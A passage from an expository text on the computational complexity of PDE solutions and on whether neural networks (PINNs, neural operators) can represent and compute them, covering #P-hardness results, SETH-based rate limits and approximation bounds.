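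The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a program can answer in polynomial time, such as whether a given assignment makes the formula true. The class NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. Whether some assignment makes the formula true is in NP, because that assignment is the proof. The class #P ("sharp P") contains the matching counting problems, such as how many assignments make the formula true. For this formula, 6 of the 16 assignments do. A formula with 50 variables has about $10^{15}$ assignments.

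Counting the solutions to a problem also determines whether any exist, so counting is at least as hard as deciding. If FP, the class of functions that a program can compute in polynomial time, contained every problem in #P, then P would equal NP. Nobody has proved or disproved that FP contains #P or that P equals NP, though most researchers expect both to be false. A problem in #P is #P-complete if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every other problem in #P.

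### An integral that counts

We can divide the interval from 0 to 1 into 16 equal pieces and label them with four binary digits, from 0000 to 1111. We put an identical smooth bump on each piece whose label makes the formula true, and let the function be zero elsewhere. A program can quickly evaluate this function at any $x$ by reading the first four binary digits of $x$, checking the formula and computing the height of the bump. Six labels make the formula true, so the integral is six times the area of one bump. With 50 variables, the function is still easy to evaluate at a point, but computing its integral exactly amounts to counting how many of about $10^{15}$ assignments make the formula true.

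One function can cover every formula if each formula has its own short interval. The bumps for formulas of length $n$ are about $2^{-n^2}$ high. They become narrower as $n$ grows, but their heights fall so much faster that every derivative tends to zero, so the function is smooth. The difference between two values of its running integral is the total area of the bumps for any chosen formula, and on the order of $n^2$ binary digits are enough to recover the number of satisfying assignments. This is the idea behind Friedman's theorem that some smooth function computable in polynomial time has a #P-complete running integral.

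The integral over the whole interval is a single number, so the only input is the number of digits the user wants. The corresponding complexity class is $\#\mathrm{P}_1$, which contains counting problems with only one input of each length. Its polynomial-time counterpart is $\mathrm{FP}_1$.

This construction needs bumps, which an analytic function cannot have. A function is analytic if a convergent power series describes it near every point, and an analytic function that is zero on an interval is zero everywhere. According to *Invitation to Real Complexity Theory* (2018), if an analytic function is computable in polynomial time, so is its integral.

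Solving the differential equation $y'=u$ with $y(0)=0$ means integrating $u$, so the solution can be #P-complete even when $u$ is easy to compute. *Complexity Theory meets Ordinary Differential Equations* (Fono, Wedlich and colleagues, 2026) extends this to every linear ordinary differential equation with constant coefficients, apart from degenerate cases such as $y'+y=u'+u$, where $y=u$ is a solution. The result covers the equations of simple electrical filters, and the paper also treats a standard model of a nerve cell. It uses the term "complexity blow-up" for cases where easily computed data lead to a solution that is much harder to compute, which is unrelated to a solution becoming infinite. It also proves that polynomial-time data never lead to a solution harder than #P.

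Nonlinear equations can be harder to solve. For $y'=f(t,y)$, with $f$ smooth enough to guarantee a unique solution, the matching class is PSPACE, the problems a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

### Poisson, Laplace and heat

Suppose a rod of length 1 has its ends in ice and a heater along its length supplies heat at the rate $f(x)$. Its steady temperature obeys Poisson's equation, $-u''=f$ with $u(0)=u(1)=0$. Integrating both sides gives

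$$u'(0)-u'(1)=\int_0^1 f(x)\,dx,$$

so the heat that leaves through the ends equals the heat put in. If a program could compute $u$ quickly to many digits, it could estimate the two slopes from temperatures very close to the ends, and it would then have the integral of $f$. Solving the equation is therefore at least as hard as integrating.

Kawamura, Steinberg and Ziegler proved that, on a ball in any number of dimensions with zero boundary values, Poisson's equation has a polynomial-time solution for every smooth polynomial-time source if and only if FP = #P. *Complexity Blowup for Solutions of the Laplace and the Diffusion Equation* (Bacho, Boche and Kutyniok, 2022) reports this result.

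Laplace's equation has no source, and the boundary values determine the solution. At the centre of a ball, the solution is the average of the boundary values, which is again an integral. Bacho and colleagues show that solutions inside the ball belong to $\#\mathrm{P}_1$ and that this bound cannot be improved. They prove a similar result for the heat equation, sharpening earlier work by Koswara, Pogudin, Selivanova and Ziegler.

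For heat in a ring, the difficulty comes from integrating the starting temperature. The equation preserves the average temperature, so the integral of $u$ over the ring is the same at time 1 as at the start. At time 1 the temperature is analytic, however rough it was at the start, so if it were computable in polynomial time, its integral would be too, and so would the integral of the starting temperature. But unless $\mathrm{FP}_1=\#\mathrm{P}_1$, some smooth starting temperatures that are easy to evaluate have integrals that cannot be computed in polynomial time.

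*Bit complexity of classical solutions of linear evolutionary systems* gives matching upper bounds. Under natural assumptions, a program can use a polynomial amount of memory to solve linear equations that evolve in time, and in general PSPACE is the best possible bound. With constant coefficients, the complexity falls to #P. The method starts from an ordinary difference scheme, whose time steps amount to raising a huge matrix to a huge power. Each entry of that power is a sum over all the paths a disturbance can take through the grid, and #P problems consist of adding up vast numbers of easily computed terms.

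These theorems describe how computing time grows with the number of digits requested, and the input data that make the problem hard encode logical formulas. The theorems do not imply that a three-digit answer takes long to compute. Unless the counting classes collapse, however, no solver, neural or otherwise, can deliver $n$ digits in time polynomial in $n$ for all smooth, easily computed data.

### The same wave described in two ways

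A string released from rest averages two values of its starting shape, as an earlier section showed, and this costs almost nothing. If the string instead starts flat and something strikes it, so that its starting velocity is $g$, the solution is

$$u(x,t)=\tfrac12\int_{x-t}^{x+t}g(y)\,dy.$$

On a ring of length 1, the wave's height at position 0 and time $\tfrac12$ is half the integral of $g$ over the whole ring. *Complexity Theory for Integrable Functions* (Bacho, Selivanova and Ziegler, 2026) concludes that for some smooth $g$ computable in polynomial time, no program computes this height in polynomial time unless $\mathrm{FP}_1=\#\mathrm{P}_1$. The wave is still computable, because there is no focusing in one dimension.

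The same paper then considers programs that receive $g$ as a list of its Fourier coefficients, the strengths of its pure waves, instead of its values at points. It calls a function Fourier-computable in polynomial time if a program can quickly compute each coefficient and the series converges fast enough in the $L^2$ norm. If $g$ has this property, so does the wave at any polynomial-time computable moment. The hard integral causes no trouble because the data already include it as the coefficient of the constant wave.

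The heat equation behaves the same way, since it only shrinks each wave by a known factor. On a ring of length 1 at time 0.1, the factor for $k=3$ is about $4\times10^{-16}$, so the waves up to $k=2$ give the solution to about 15 digits.

The difficulty now lies in converting between a function's point values and its Fourier coefficients. Computing the constant coefficient from point values means integrating. Computing a point value from the coefficients can be hard too, because the value at 0 is the sum of all of them. Bacho and colleagues construct a smooth function whose coefficients are all easy to compute but whose value at 0 encodes a $\#\mathrm{P}_1$-hard problem. Its $k$-th coefficient is no larger than $k^{-\log k}$, so computing $n$ binary digits of the sum takes about $2^{\sqrt n}$ terms. That is about a thousand terms for 100 digits, but about $10^{30}$ for 10,000.

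A Fourier neural operator does not avoid this cost, since it calculates its waves from sampled values of the data.

### Measuring cost by gradient descent

Most PDEs have no solution formula that exposes an integral. Suarez Cardona, Boche and Kutyniok (2025), in *A Variational Framework for the Complexity of PDE Solutions*, instead estimate the cost of a particular numerical method. For an equation $\mathcal N[u]=f$ with boundary values $g$, they take a loss much like that of a PINN,

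$$\mathcal L[u]=\|\mathcal N[u]-f\|^2+\|u-g\|_{\text{boundary}}^2,$$

but they minimise it over polynomials of degree at most $n$ in each variable. Gradient descent changes the coefficients $\theta$ by $\theta^{j+1}=\theta^j-\tau\nabla\mathcal L(\theta^j)$, where $\tau$ is the step size. The error again has an approximation part, an integration part and an optimisation part. The degree and the number of steps needed for an error of $2^{-N}$ then give an upper limit on the cost of $N$ binary digits.

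The optimisation part shrinks quickly if the loss is convex and grows at least quadratically away from the solution $u^*$,

$$\mathcal L[u]-\mathcal L[u^*]\ge\mu\,\|u-u^*\|^2,$$

and if the gradient changes at most $\Lambda$ times as fast as the coefficients. Each step then multiplies the bound on this part by $1-\mu/\Lambda$. If $\mu/\Lambda=0.1$, about 22 steps reduce it tenfold.

The approximation part shrinks quickly if the solution is analytic on a slightly larger region of the complex plane. The error of the best polynomial of degree $n$ then falls like $\rho^{-n}$ for some $\rho>1$, so each extra digit of accuracy needs only a fixed increase in degree. The solution is therefore computable in polynomial time if the loss meets these conditions, the data and the solution are analytic, and a program can apply the equation to polynomials in polynomial time.

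"Polynomial time" here means polynomial in the number of digits when the dimension is fixed. The number of coefficients grows exponentially with dimension, and a polynomial of degree 20 in each of ten variables has $21^{10}\approx1.7\times10^{13}$ of them. For some equations, networks can avoid this growth. The proof also treats $\mu/\Lambda$ as fixed, but both constants change with the degree $n$. The true number of steps is therefore larger, though probably still polynomial.

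The framework gives a polynomial-time algorithm for Poisson's equation on a cube, with error measured in the energy norm, if the source and boundary data are analytic and compatible at the edges and corners. This is consistent with the result of Kawamura, Steinberg and Ziegler, because their hard sources are smooth but not analytic.

The eikonal equation illustrates the opposite case. It requires the slope of $u$ to have size 1 everywhere, and one solution is the distance to a given set on which $u$ is zero. If the set consists of the points $-\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$ on a line, the solution between them is $\tfrac12-|x|$, which has a kink at 0. The data are simple, but the solution is not analytic. Bernstein showed that the best polynomial approximation of degree $n$ to $|x|$ on $[-1,1]$ has an error of about $0.28/n$. An error of 0.001 therefore requires a degree of about 280, and each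 further digit of accuracy requires ten times the degree. Suarez Cardona and colleagues conclude that the eikonal equation has a complexity blow-up.

This conclusion depends entirely on how they represent functions. Their definition of polynomial time requires polynomials that converge exponentially fast, but they note that $|x|$ is computable in polynomial time by the usual definition, since a program only has to read $x$ and drop the sign. A neural network with two units also represents $|x|$ exactly, as $\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x)$. The example shows that polynomials are a poor way to represent a function with a kink. Friedman's theorem, by contrast, uses the usual definition, and it still applies if the program represents the answer differently. The eikonal loss is also not convex, because $u$ and $-u$ solve the equation equally well, so the upper limits on computation do not carry over to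 it.

### A formula written as a neural network

The results so far describe how the amount of computation grows with the number of digits. For a solver that works to only a few digits, the more practical question is how fast the error falls as the solver does more work. *Computational Math with Neural Networks Is Hard* (Feischl, Grässle and Zehetgruber, 2025) studies this for problems whose data are a neural network. The algorithm receives every weight of the network, so the finite-information argument does not apply. The paper assumes that the network already exists, so its results do not rely on the NP-hardness of training one.

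Their networks use the function $\max(0,t)$, known as ReLU, in every hidden layer. Two ReLU units make a ramp,

$$r(t)=\frac{\max(0,\,2t-1)-\max(0,\,2t-2+2\eta)}{1-2\eta},$$

which is 0 for $t\le\tfrac12$ and 1 for $t\ge1-\eta$, where $\eta$ is a fixed number below $\tfrac12$. The ramp turns a formula into a network in three layers:

1. Replace each occurrence of $x_i$ by $r(x_i)$ and each occurrence of $\lnot x_i$ by $r(1-x_i)$.
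2. For each clause, add up these values and apply the ramp, which gives a number $c$.
3. Apply the ramp to $1-\sum(1-c)$, where the sum covers all the clauses.

For the formula with four variables, the three hidden layers have 14, 9 and 2 units. With $\eta=0.4$, the ramp reaches 1 at 0.6. At the point $(0.9,0.1,0.9,0.2)$, near the satisfying assignment 1010, all three clauses give 1 and so does the network. At $(0.9,0.9,0.9,0.2)$, near 1110, the third clause gives 0 and so does the network.

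If no assignment satisfies the formula, the network is zero on the whole cube $[0,1]^n$. Rounding any point of the cube to the nearest corner gives an assignment that makes some clause false. At the original point, each term of that clause is therefore at most $\tfrac12$ before the ramp, and the ramp sends it to 0. The clause then gives 0, so the network's output is 0.

If some assignment satisfies the formula, the network equals 1 on a small cube of side $\eta$ at that corner, so its integral is at least $\eta^n$. In the example, the six satisfying corners give an integral of at least $6\times0.4^4\approx0.15$. Any method that can distinguish the integral from zero therefore decides whether the formula is satisfiable.

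### How fast can the error fall?

With many variables the integral may be tiny. Taking $\eta$ just below $\tfrac12$, a formula with one satisfying assignment gives an integral $I$ of roughly $2^{-n}$. Since the network's values lie between 0 and 1, its $L^2$ norm is at most $\sqrt I$. Suppose an algorithm that takes $N$ steps has an error of at most

$$C\,\|\text{network}\|_{L^2}\,N^{-\gamma}+C^2N^{-2\gamma}$$

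for every such network. To distinguish $I$ from zero, $N^{-\gamma}$ must be somewhat smaller than $\sqrt I\approx2^{-n/2}$, which takes about $2^{n/(2\gamma)}$ steps. With $\gamma=\tfrac12$ that is $2^n$ steps, no better than trying every assignment. With $\gamma=1$ it would be $2^{n/2}$. For 50 variables, that is 34 million steps instead of $10^{15}$.

Computer scientists doubt that such a shortcut exists. If every clause has at most $k$ terms, some algorithms take about $\big(2(1-\tfrac1k)\big)^n$ steps. The base is 1.33 for $k=3$, 1.8 for $k=10$ and 1.98 for $k=100$. The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) states that the best possible base also approaches 2 as $k$ grows. Feischl and colleagues prove that, under SETH, no algorithm achieves a fixed rate $\gamma$ above $\tfrac12$ for all networks of this kind. Their networks are sparse, with few weights per layer, and the result holds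 even if the weights are bounded by 2.

The Monte Carlo method achieves this rate, apart from logarithmic factors. It averages the network's values at random points, and its error falls in proportion to $N^{-1/2}$, so reducing the error tenfold takes 100 times the work. If a minute of computing gives an error of 1 per cent, then 0.1 per cent takes 100 minutes and 0.01 per cent takes about a week.

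The limit holds even for networks with a single input, so it is not a consequence of high dimension. A small network can compute a function on $[0,1]$ that rises from 0 to 1, stays level and comes back down. Applying this function repeatedly to one number $t$ produces $n$ coordinates. For every string of $n$ zeros and ones, there is an interval of $t$ of length $\eta^n$ where these coordinates are each within $\eta$ of the corresponding digit. The network needs about one more layer for each coordinate.

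The same limit applies to Poisson's equation. Suppose the heat source $f$ on the rod of length 1 is such a network, multiplied by a function that falls to zero near the ends. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the source and the temperature are both zero. If it is satisfiable, the temperature everywhere between $\tfrac18$ and $\tfrac78$ is at least $\tfrac1{64}$ of the total heat supplied. One can therefore tell from the size of the temperature whether the formula is satisfiable, so under SETH no algorithm can solve the equation for all such sources at a fixed rate above $\tfrac12$ in the $L^2$ norm. The same holds in any fixed number of dimensions. In a related problem, a network encodes the entries of a huge matrix, and multiplying the matrix by a vector to the accuracy that the proof requires takes nearly as long as writing out every entry.

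The theorem for Poisson's equation assumes that the solver returns its answer in a form whose $L^2$ norm is quick to compute. Values on a grid qualify, but a deep network may not, because computing its norm is an integration problem. The theorem therefore does not rule out a fast solver that returns a network, although a user might be unable to compute simple quantities from that network. The theorem limits how quickly a general method can compute the solution from the source, but a small network that accurately represents the solution could still exist.

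A PINN's loss is also an integral over a region, which users often estimate by Monte Carlo. The theorem does not strictly cover this integral, because PINNs for second-order equations need a smooth activation function such as $\tanh$ instead of ReLU. Still, the result makes it seem unlikely that any general rule can integrate every deep network much faster than random sampling.

### Easier networks

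Integrating a network with one hidden layer is fast. The network's integral is a weighted sum of the integrals of its units. Each unit computes $\max(0,a\cdot x-b)$, which varies only in the direction of $a$. Its integral over a ball has an explicit formula, and its integral over a cube reduces to a one-dimensional integral that a standard quadrature rule computes efficiently.

Feischl and colleagues can still encode satisfiability with two hidden layers, but the gap between zero and non-zero integrals shrinks to $(\eta/k)^n$, so the resulting limit on the rate is much weaker. For $k=3$ it excludes no rate below about 3, and for larger $k$ it is weaker still.

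Ordinary networks may also be easier to integrate than these constructions. An earlier result shows that quasi-Monte Carlo integration, which spreads its sample points evenly instead of randomly, suits randomly initialised networks well. In the paper's tests, it did not work reliably on functions modelled on the hard cases. The paper leaves open whether some useful class of networks, beyond the smooth functions that classical methods already handle, always allows faster integration.

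### Which hypotheses remain unproved

All these lower limits depend on unproven assumptions. The limit on rates assumes SETH, and the result for Poisson's equation on a ball assumes FP ≠ #P. SETH implies P ≠ NP, which in turn implies FP ≠ #P, so a proof of P ≠ NP would make the Poisson result unconditional. The heat and wave results would remain conditional, because they assume $\mathrm{FP}_1\ne\#\mathrm{P}_1$, which implies FP ≠ #P but which nobody has derived from P ≠ NP.

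On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of a related result, VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The theorem shows that the permanent, a sum of products of a matrix's entries that resembles the determinant but has no minus signs, cannot be computed over ordinary numbers with polynomially many additions and multiplications. Computing the permanent of a matrix of zeros and ones is a #P-complete counting problem, so the theorem is an algebraic counterpart of FP ≠ #P. Whether FP equals #P is still open, because the theorem does not exclude a fast program that also inspects digits, compares numbers and chooses its next step accordingly.

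## Does an accurate network for the solution exist?

The limits that Feischl and colleagues proved apply to computing a solution, so a small network that represents the solution accurately could still exist. Whether one does depends only on how closely networks of a given size can match the solution, not on training, data or computing time.

### What universal approximation leaves out

The basic result is the universal approximation theorem. Cybenko published an early form of it in 1989. For any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any error $\varepsilon>0$, some network with one hidden layer of $\tanh$ units is within $\varepsilon$ of the function at every point of the region.

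This applies to the continuous solution of any PDE, however hard the equation is to solve, including the wave whose amplitude at the centre is the uncomputable number $s$. For every $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a network within $\varepsilon$ of that wave. But no program can produce such a network for every $\varepsilon$, because evaluating the networks at the centre would compute $s$.

The theorem does not specify how many units the network needs or how to find its weights. It also does not cover derivatives. The rippled candidate for the heated rod showed that a function can be very close to the solution and still have a large residual, so a PINN needs a network whose derivatives are accurate too.

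### Network size for smooth solutions

De Ryck, Lanthaler and Mishra (2021), in *On the approximation of functions by tanh neural networks*, give explicit sizes. Let $u$ be a function on the unit cube in $d$ dimensions with $s$ continuous derivatives. For every whole number $N>3d/2$ there is a $\tanh$ network $\hat u$ with two hidden layers such that

$$|u-\hat u|\le \frac{C}{N^{s}},\qquad |D^k u-D^k\hat u|\le \frac{C'(\ln N)^k}{N^{s-k}}\quad(1\le k<s),$$

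where $D^k$ stands for any derivative of order $k$. The second hidden layer has at most $6N$ units in one dimension and $315N^3$ in three. The first grows only in proportion to $N$. The constant $C$ can be as close as we like to $\frac{1}{s!}\big(\frac{3d}{2}\big)^s$ times the largest $s$-th derivative of $u$.

Suppose we know only that the fourth derivatives of $u$ are at most 1. In one dimension, an error of 0.001 needs $N=4$ and 24 units in the second layer, and an error of $10^{-6}$ needs 132 units. In three dimensions the same errors need about 544,000 and 87 million units.

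These numbers are much smaller for smoother solutions. If the tenth derivatives are also at most 1, as they are for $\sin x\sin y\sin z$, then $N=5$ gives an error of $10^{-7}$ in three dimensions with 39,375 units in the second layer.

A PINN for a second-order equation needs accurate second derivatives, so its error falls more slowly. With $s=4$ it falls like $N^{-2}$, apart from the logarithm. Each further digit of accuracy then takes about 3 times as many units in one dimension, 32 times in three and 100,000 times in ten. In general the number of units grows like $\varepsilon^{-d/(s-k)}$, so the curse of dimensionality remains.

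The proof divides the cube into $N^d$ small cubes, approximates $u$ by a polynomial on each, and uses steep $\tanh$ units to switch each polynomial on in its own cube. The polynomials themselves come from cancellation between units. For example,

$$y^3\approx\frac{3\tanh(hy/2)-\tanh(3hy/2)}{h^3}.$$

For $|y|\le1$ the error is at most about $h^2$. With $h=0.01$ this bound is 0.0001, but the output weights are 3 million and $-1$ million. The bound on the weights grows very fast with $N$, like $N^{10.5}$ in one dimension for $s=4$ and $k=2$. Such a network exists mathematically, but ordinary computer arithmetic may not be precise enough to evaluate it accurately.

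These rates depend on the solution being smooth. De Ryck and Mishra apply them to the Navier–Stokes equations, but only up to a time when a smooth solution provably exists. At a shock, the solution jumps, so it has no derivatives to bound. De Ryck and Mishra report that about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ units still give an average error of $\varepsilon$ for one-dimensional equations with shocks.

### Escaping the curse of dimensionality

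The Black–Scholes equation gives the fair price of a financial option as a function of the current prices of its underlying assets, so the equation's dimension is the number of assets. E, Han and Jentzen (2020), in *Algorithms for Solving High Dimensional PDEs*, put the limit for sparse grids, which use fewer points than ordinary grids, at around ten dimensions. However, a bank may need to price an option that depends on a hundred assets.

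*A proof that artificial neural networks overcome the curse of dimensionality* (2018) shows that for Black–Scholes equations the number of parameters needed grows at most polynomially in the dimension and in $1/\varepsilon$. The proof constructs a network that imitates a Monte Carlo calculation. The Feynman–Kac formula expresses the solution, which is the option's price today, as the average payoff over random future prices. In this model, each asset's future price is its present price $x_i$ times a random factor.

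Suppose the option pays the amount by which the average price of $d$ assets exceeds $K$, or nothing if it does not. Ignoring interest, $m$ random draws of the factors $R_{ij}$ give the estimate

$$u(x)\approx\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\max\Big(0,\ \frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d R_{ij}x_i-K\Big).$$

This formula is a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Each draw gives one hidden unit with input weights $R_{ij}/d$ and output weight $1/m$, so the network has $m(d+2)$ parameters.

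If the payoff has standard deviation at most $\sigma$, an estimate from $m$ draws has a mean-square error of at most $\sigma^2/m$ for every list of starting prices, and therefore also on average over any range of them. At least one set of draws must have an error no larger than this average, and that set gives an accurate network. For 100 assets, a network built from 10,000 draws has about a million parameters and a root-mean-square error of at most $\sigma/100$, while a grid with ten points per asset would have $10^{100}$ points.

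The method extends to linear Kolmogorov equations, which include the heat equation and describe the average behaviour of randomly moving particles. It requires the drift and the size of the random motion to be affine functions of position (linear plus a constant). A small network must also be able to represent the payoff, or the initial temperature, accurately. This second condition is necessary because the solution at time zero is the payoff or initial temperature.

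For a nonlinear equation such as $u_t=\Delta u+F(u)$, the unknown $u$ appears inside the average. Multilevel Picard methods start from the guess $u=0$ and substitute each guess into the formula to get the next one. They estimate the differences between successive guesses by Monte Carlo, using few samples for the later differences, which are small but take more computation to sample. E and colleagues report that, for a wide class of such equations, the computation needed to approximate the solution at one point grows in proportion to $d$ and only slightly faster than $\varepsilon^{-2}$.

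Networks can imitate this method too. De Ryck and Mishra extend the results to PINNs, for Kolmogorov equations and for nonlinear heat equations in which $F$ is a polynomial. They show that, for these equations, small networks exist whose residual is also small, provided certain derivatives of the solution do not grow too fast with dimension.

Another approach uses Barron functions, which are functions $f$ for which $\int|\hat f(\xi)|\,|\xi|\,d\xi$ is finite, where $\hat f$ is the Fourier transform of $f$. A network with one hidden layer of $m$ units can approximate such a function with an error proportional to $1/\sqrt m$ in any dimension. For Poisson's equation on a cube with no flow through the boundary, a source with a small Barron norm gives a solution with a small Barron norm.

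However, the norm itself can grow exponentially with the dimension, and the number of units in the bound grows with the square of the norm. For example, if a function is a product of 100 one-variable factors and $\int|\hat f|$ is 1.1 for each, its norm is at least $1.1^{100}\approx13{,}800$.

All these theorems concern the existence of small networks. E and colleagues noted in 2020 that nobody had proved that any training method finds them.

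### The curse of parametric complexity

A neural operator takes a whole function as input, so its input space is infinite-dimensional. Lanthaler and Stuart (2023), in *The Parametric Complexity of Operator Learning*, proved that in this setting, the smoothness of the target operator alone does not guarantee that a small network can approximate it accurately.

They consider a set of inputs that contains every function of the form

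$$A\sum_{j\ge1}j^{-\alpha}y_j e_j,\qquad 0\le y_j\le1,$$

where the $e_j$ are waves of increasing frequency and the numbers $y_j$ are free. A larger $\alpha$ means smoother inputs. For any $r$ and any $\delta>0$, there is a map $S$ from these inputs to single numbers that can be differentiated $r$ times, yet every ReLU-based neural operator within a small enough $\varepsilon$ of $S$ has at least

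$$\exp\!\big(c\,\varepsilon^{-1/((\alpha+1+\delta)r)}\big)$$

parameters. The constant $c>0$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$.

For functions with two bounded derivatives on an interval, $\alpha$ can be just above 3, so with $r=1$ the exponent is roughly $c\,\varepsilon^{-1/4}$. If $c$ were 1, reaching an error of $10^{-4}$ would take at least about 22,000 parameters, and reaching $10^{-8}$ would take at least about $10^{43}$.

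To prove this, Lanthaler and Stuart fix all but the first $D$ of the numbers $y_j$. The map $S$ then becomes a function on a $D$-dimensional cube, and some smooth functions on such a cube need a number of parameters that grows like a power of $1/\varepsilon$, with an exponent proportional to $D$. They combine such functions for every $D$ into one map. The $D$ that gives the strongest bound grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so the bound for the combined map is exponential instead of a fixed power of $1/\varepsilon$.

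The bound covers DeepONets, and a variant covers Fourier neural operators. *Operator Learning of Lipschitz Operators* (2024) shows that the curse remains when the error is averaged over inputs instead of measured in the worst case. *Multiple Neural Operators Achieve Near-Optimal Rates for Multi-Task Learning* (2026) shows that it also holds when one network has to approximate many operators. Networks with some unusual activation functions avoid the bound on the number of parameters, but Lanthaler and Stuart suspect that storing their weights would then take exponentially many bits.

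### Why PDE solution operators can be much simpler

Lanthaler and Stuart designed their hard map for the proof, and it does not come from a PDE. The solution operator for heat on a periodic rod is far simpler, because it only shrinks each wave in the initial temperature by a known factor. Except at very early times, using only a handful of these factors gives high accuracy.

Nonlinear equations can also have enough structure to avoid the curse. Lanthaler and Stuart show this for Hamilton–Jacobi equations, which arise in mechanics and control. For a short time, while the solution stays smooth, its value at a point depends only on the initial value and slope at one other point. A network of fixed input dimension can learn that dependence once and reuse it for every initial function.

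Schaeffer (2026), in *Neural Network Approximation and Structural Complexity of Semilinear PDEs with Lower Bounds*, gives upper and lower bounds for a much larger family,

$$u_t+Lu=f(u,\nabla u),$$

where $L$ is a linear smoothing operator such as $-\Delta$. The family includes reaction–diffusion equations, the viscous Burgers equation and the two-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations. Its solutions satisfy

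$$u(t)=e^{-tL}u_0+\int_0^t e^{-(t-s)L}f\big(u(s),\nabla u(s)\big)\,ds,$$

where $e^{-tL}$ solves the equation without $f$.

Over a short enough time, substituting a guess into the right-hand side at least halves its error. About 20 substitutions therefore reduce the error a millionfold, and the network can use the same weights for each one. The smoothing removes fine waves, so the network needs only a limited number of waves. The network can also stay small because the nonlinear part, $f$, combines only a few numbers at a time, the values of $u$ and its slopes at one point, and does so in the same way at every point. A general operator, such as the hard map, may combine all the coordinates of its input in any way.

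The number of trainable parameters has two parts. The part for $f$ depends on how smooth $f$ is. When $f$ is a polynomial, as in the Navier–Stokes equations, this part grows only like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, because deep ReLU networks need few parameters to approximate the product of two numbers accurately.

The number of parameters for the initial data grows like $\varepsilon^{-d/q}$ in $d$ space dimensions, where $q$ is the number of derivatives the solution has beyond those counted in the error norm. With $d=2$ and $q=4$, an error 100 times smaller needs ten times as many of these parameters. For the Navier–Stokes equations, they eventually make up most of the network's parameters as the error shrinks. The count includes each shared weight only once, so the computation needed to run the network grows faster.

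The lower bounds show that much of this network size is unavoidable. For laws $f$ that depend on the slope of $u$ and have $s\ge2$ derivatives, any network whose weights vary continuously with $f$ needs about $\varepsilon^{-1/s}$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors. The upper bound matches this rate for viscous Hamilton–Jacobi equations. Training can violate the continuity assumption, because two runs on almost the same equation can produce very different weights.

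Reaching longer times requires repeating the short-time network, which can make the constants grow exponentially with the final time. The results assume that a solution exists throughout that time, so they do not apply to a flow after it blows up.

### ReLU networks and second derivatives

A network can be large enough and still be unsuitable for the equation. A ReLU network is made of flat pieces joined at kinks, so its second derivatives are zero wherever they exist. *On the Compatibility between Neural Networks and Partial Differential Equations* (Leng and Thiyagalingam, 2022) shows that, as a result, no ReLU network can satisfy the wave equation for a vibrating membrane when a force acts on it. When no force acts, every ReLU network satisfies the equation, even one that looks nothing like a wave.

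The same thing happens with the heated rod. Suppose a ReLU network stays close to $\sin x$ at all times instead of cooling. Its time derivative is zero and the software computes $u_{xx}=0$, so the residual in $u_t=u_{xx}$ is zero at almost every point. The boundary and initial terms are also nearly zero. The PINN loss is therefore close to zero, but at time 1 the centre of the rod should have cooled to 0.37, and the network still gives about 1.

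ReLU networks can approximate a smooth solution and its slope well, so Leng and Thiyagalingam go too far in concluding that these networks cannot provide feasible solutions of second-order equations. The problem comes from combining ReLU with a loss that contains second derivatives. Finite elements also use piecewise linear functions, but they work because they solve a weak form of the equation, in which integration by parts has already removed the second derivative. Leng and Thiyagalingam list the weak form among the remedies, along with smooth activation functions and rewriting the equation as a system of first-order equations.

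### When no best network exists

Smooth activation functions have a subtler problem. For a network of fixed size, the loss may have no minimum, only a value that networks approach without reaching. Fernández (2026), in *Singular Parameters and Missing Limits in Neural PDE Solvers*, gives the example

$$u_h(x)=\frac{\tanh(x+h)-\tanh(x-h)}{2h}.$$

As $h$ shrinks, this two-unit network approaches the derivative of $\tanh$, which is $\operatorname{sech}^2x$, and its error is at most about $h^2/3$. With $h=0.01$, the error is about 0.00003 and the output weights are $\pm50$. With $h=0.0001$, the weights are $\pm5{,}000$.

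No finite network with one hidden layer of $\tanh$ units equals $\operatorname{sech}^2 x$, because the two functions grow at different rates near their singular points in the complex plane. Near a singular point $z_0$, a sum of $\tanh$ units grows at most like $1/|z-z_0|$, while $\operatorname{sech}^2 z$ grows like $1/|z-z_0|^2$.

We can choose $f$ and the boundary slopes so that $\operatorname{sech}^2x$ solves $-u''+u=f$, and train a network by minimising the energy of this equation. A network's energy exceeds the minimum by half the square of its energy-norm error, so networks with at least two units can get arbitrarily close to the minimum, but none reaches it.

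When no network attains the infimum of the loss, the weights must grow without limit along any sequence of networks whose loss approaches it. *The Coercivity Gap in Neural PDE Solvers* (2026) proves this for any fixed architecture whose output and loss depend continuously on the weights. If the weights stayed bounded, a subsequence would converge to a network that attains the infimum. The weights can also grow when such a network exists, if the architecture can represent the same function in many ways.

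For a related class of models, which add up shifted copies of one fixed function, Fernández shows that the loss can approach a lowest value without reaching it, for a target and for every target close to it. If the user limits the output weights to size $R$, the best loss exceeds that value by an amount proportional to $1/R^2$.

Rounding errors also limit accuracy. In single precision, a common choice for training, subtracting two nearly equal values of $\tanh$ and dividing by $2h$ leaves a rounding error of about $3\times10^{-8}/h$, so the best achievable error in the two-unit example is roughly $10^{-5}$.

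Fernández fixes this by adding the missing derivative, here $\operatorname{sech}^2$, to the model as a separate unit. Adding derivatives in this way guarantees that a best model exists for sums of shifted functions on the whole line. On a bounded interval this may not be enough, because a unit whose centre moves far away can approach a constant that the model does not contain.

### What an existence theorem promises a user

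The approximation theorems guarantee a network within $\varepsilon$ of the solution, even when no best network exists. This guarantee depends on properties of a solution that the user does not yet have. Suppose the solution on a unit square has an internal layer of width 0.01, so that its fourth derivatives are about $10^8$. For an error of 0.001, the bound of De Ryck and colleagues for four derivatives then gives about 35 million units in the second layer. Raissi and colleagues accurately solved Burgers' equation, whose solution also has a sharp layer, using a network with 3,021 parameters. The bound guarantees that a network of the stated size is large enough, but a much smaller one may be too.

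The theorem is most useful for diagnosis. If a network at least as large as the bound gives a poor answer, the error comes from the loss, the sample points, the arithmetic or the training, because the network is large enough to represent the solution. But the theorem does not show which network of a given shape is accurate, or guarantee that training will find it or that a given number of solved examples will be enough to identify it.

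## Can training find the accurate network?

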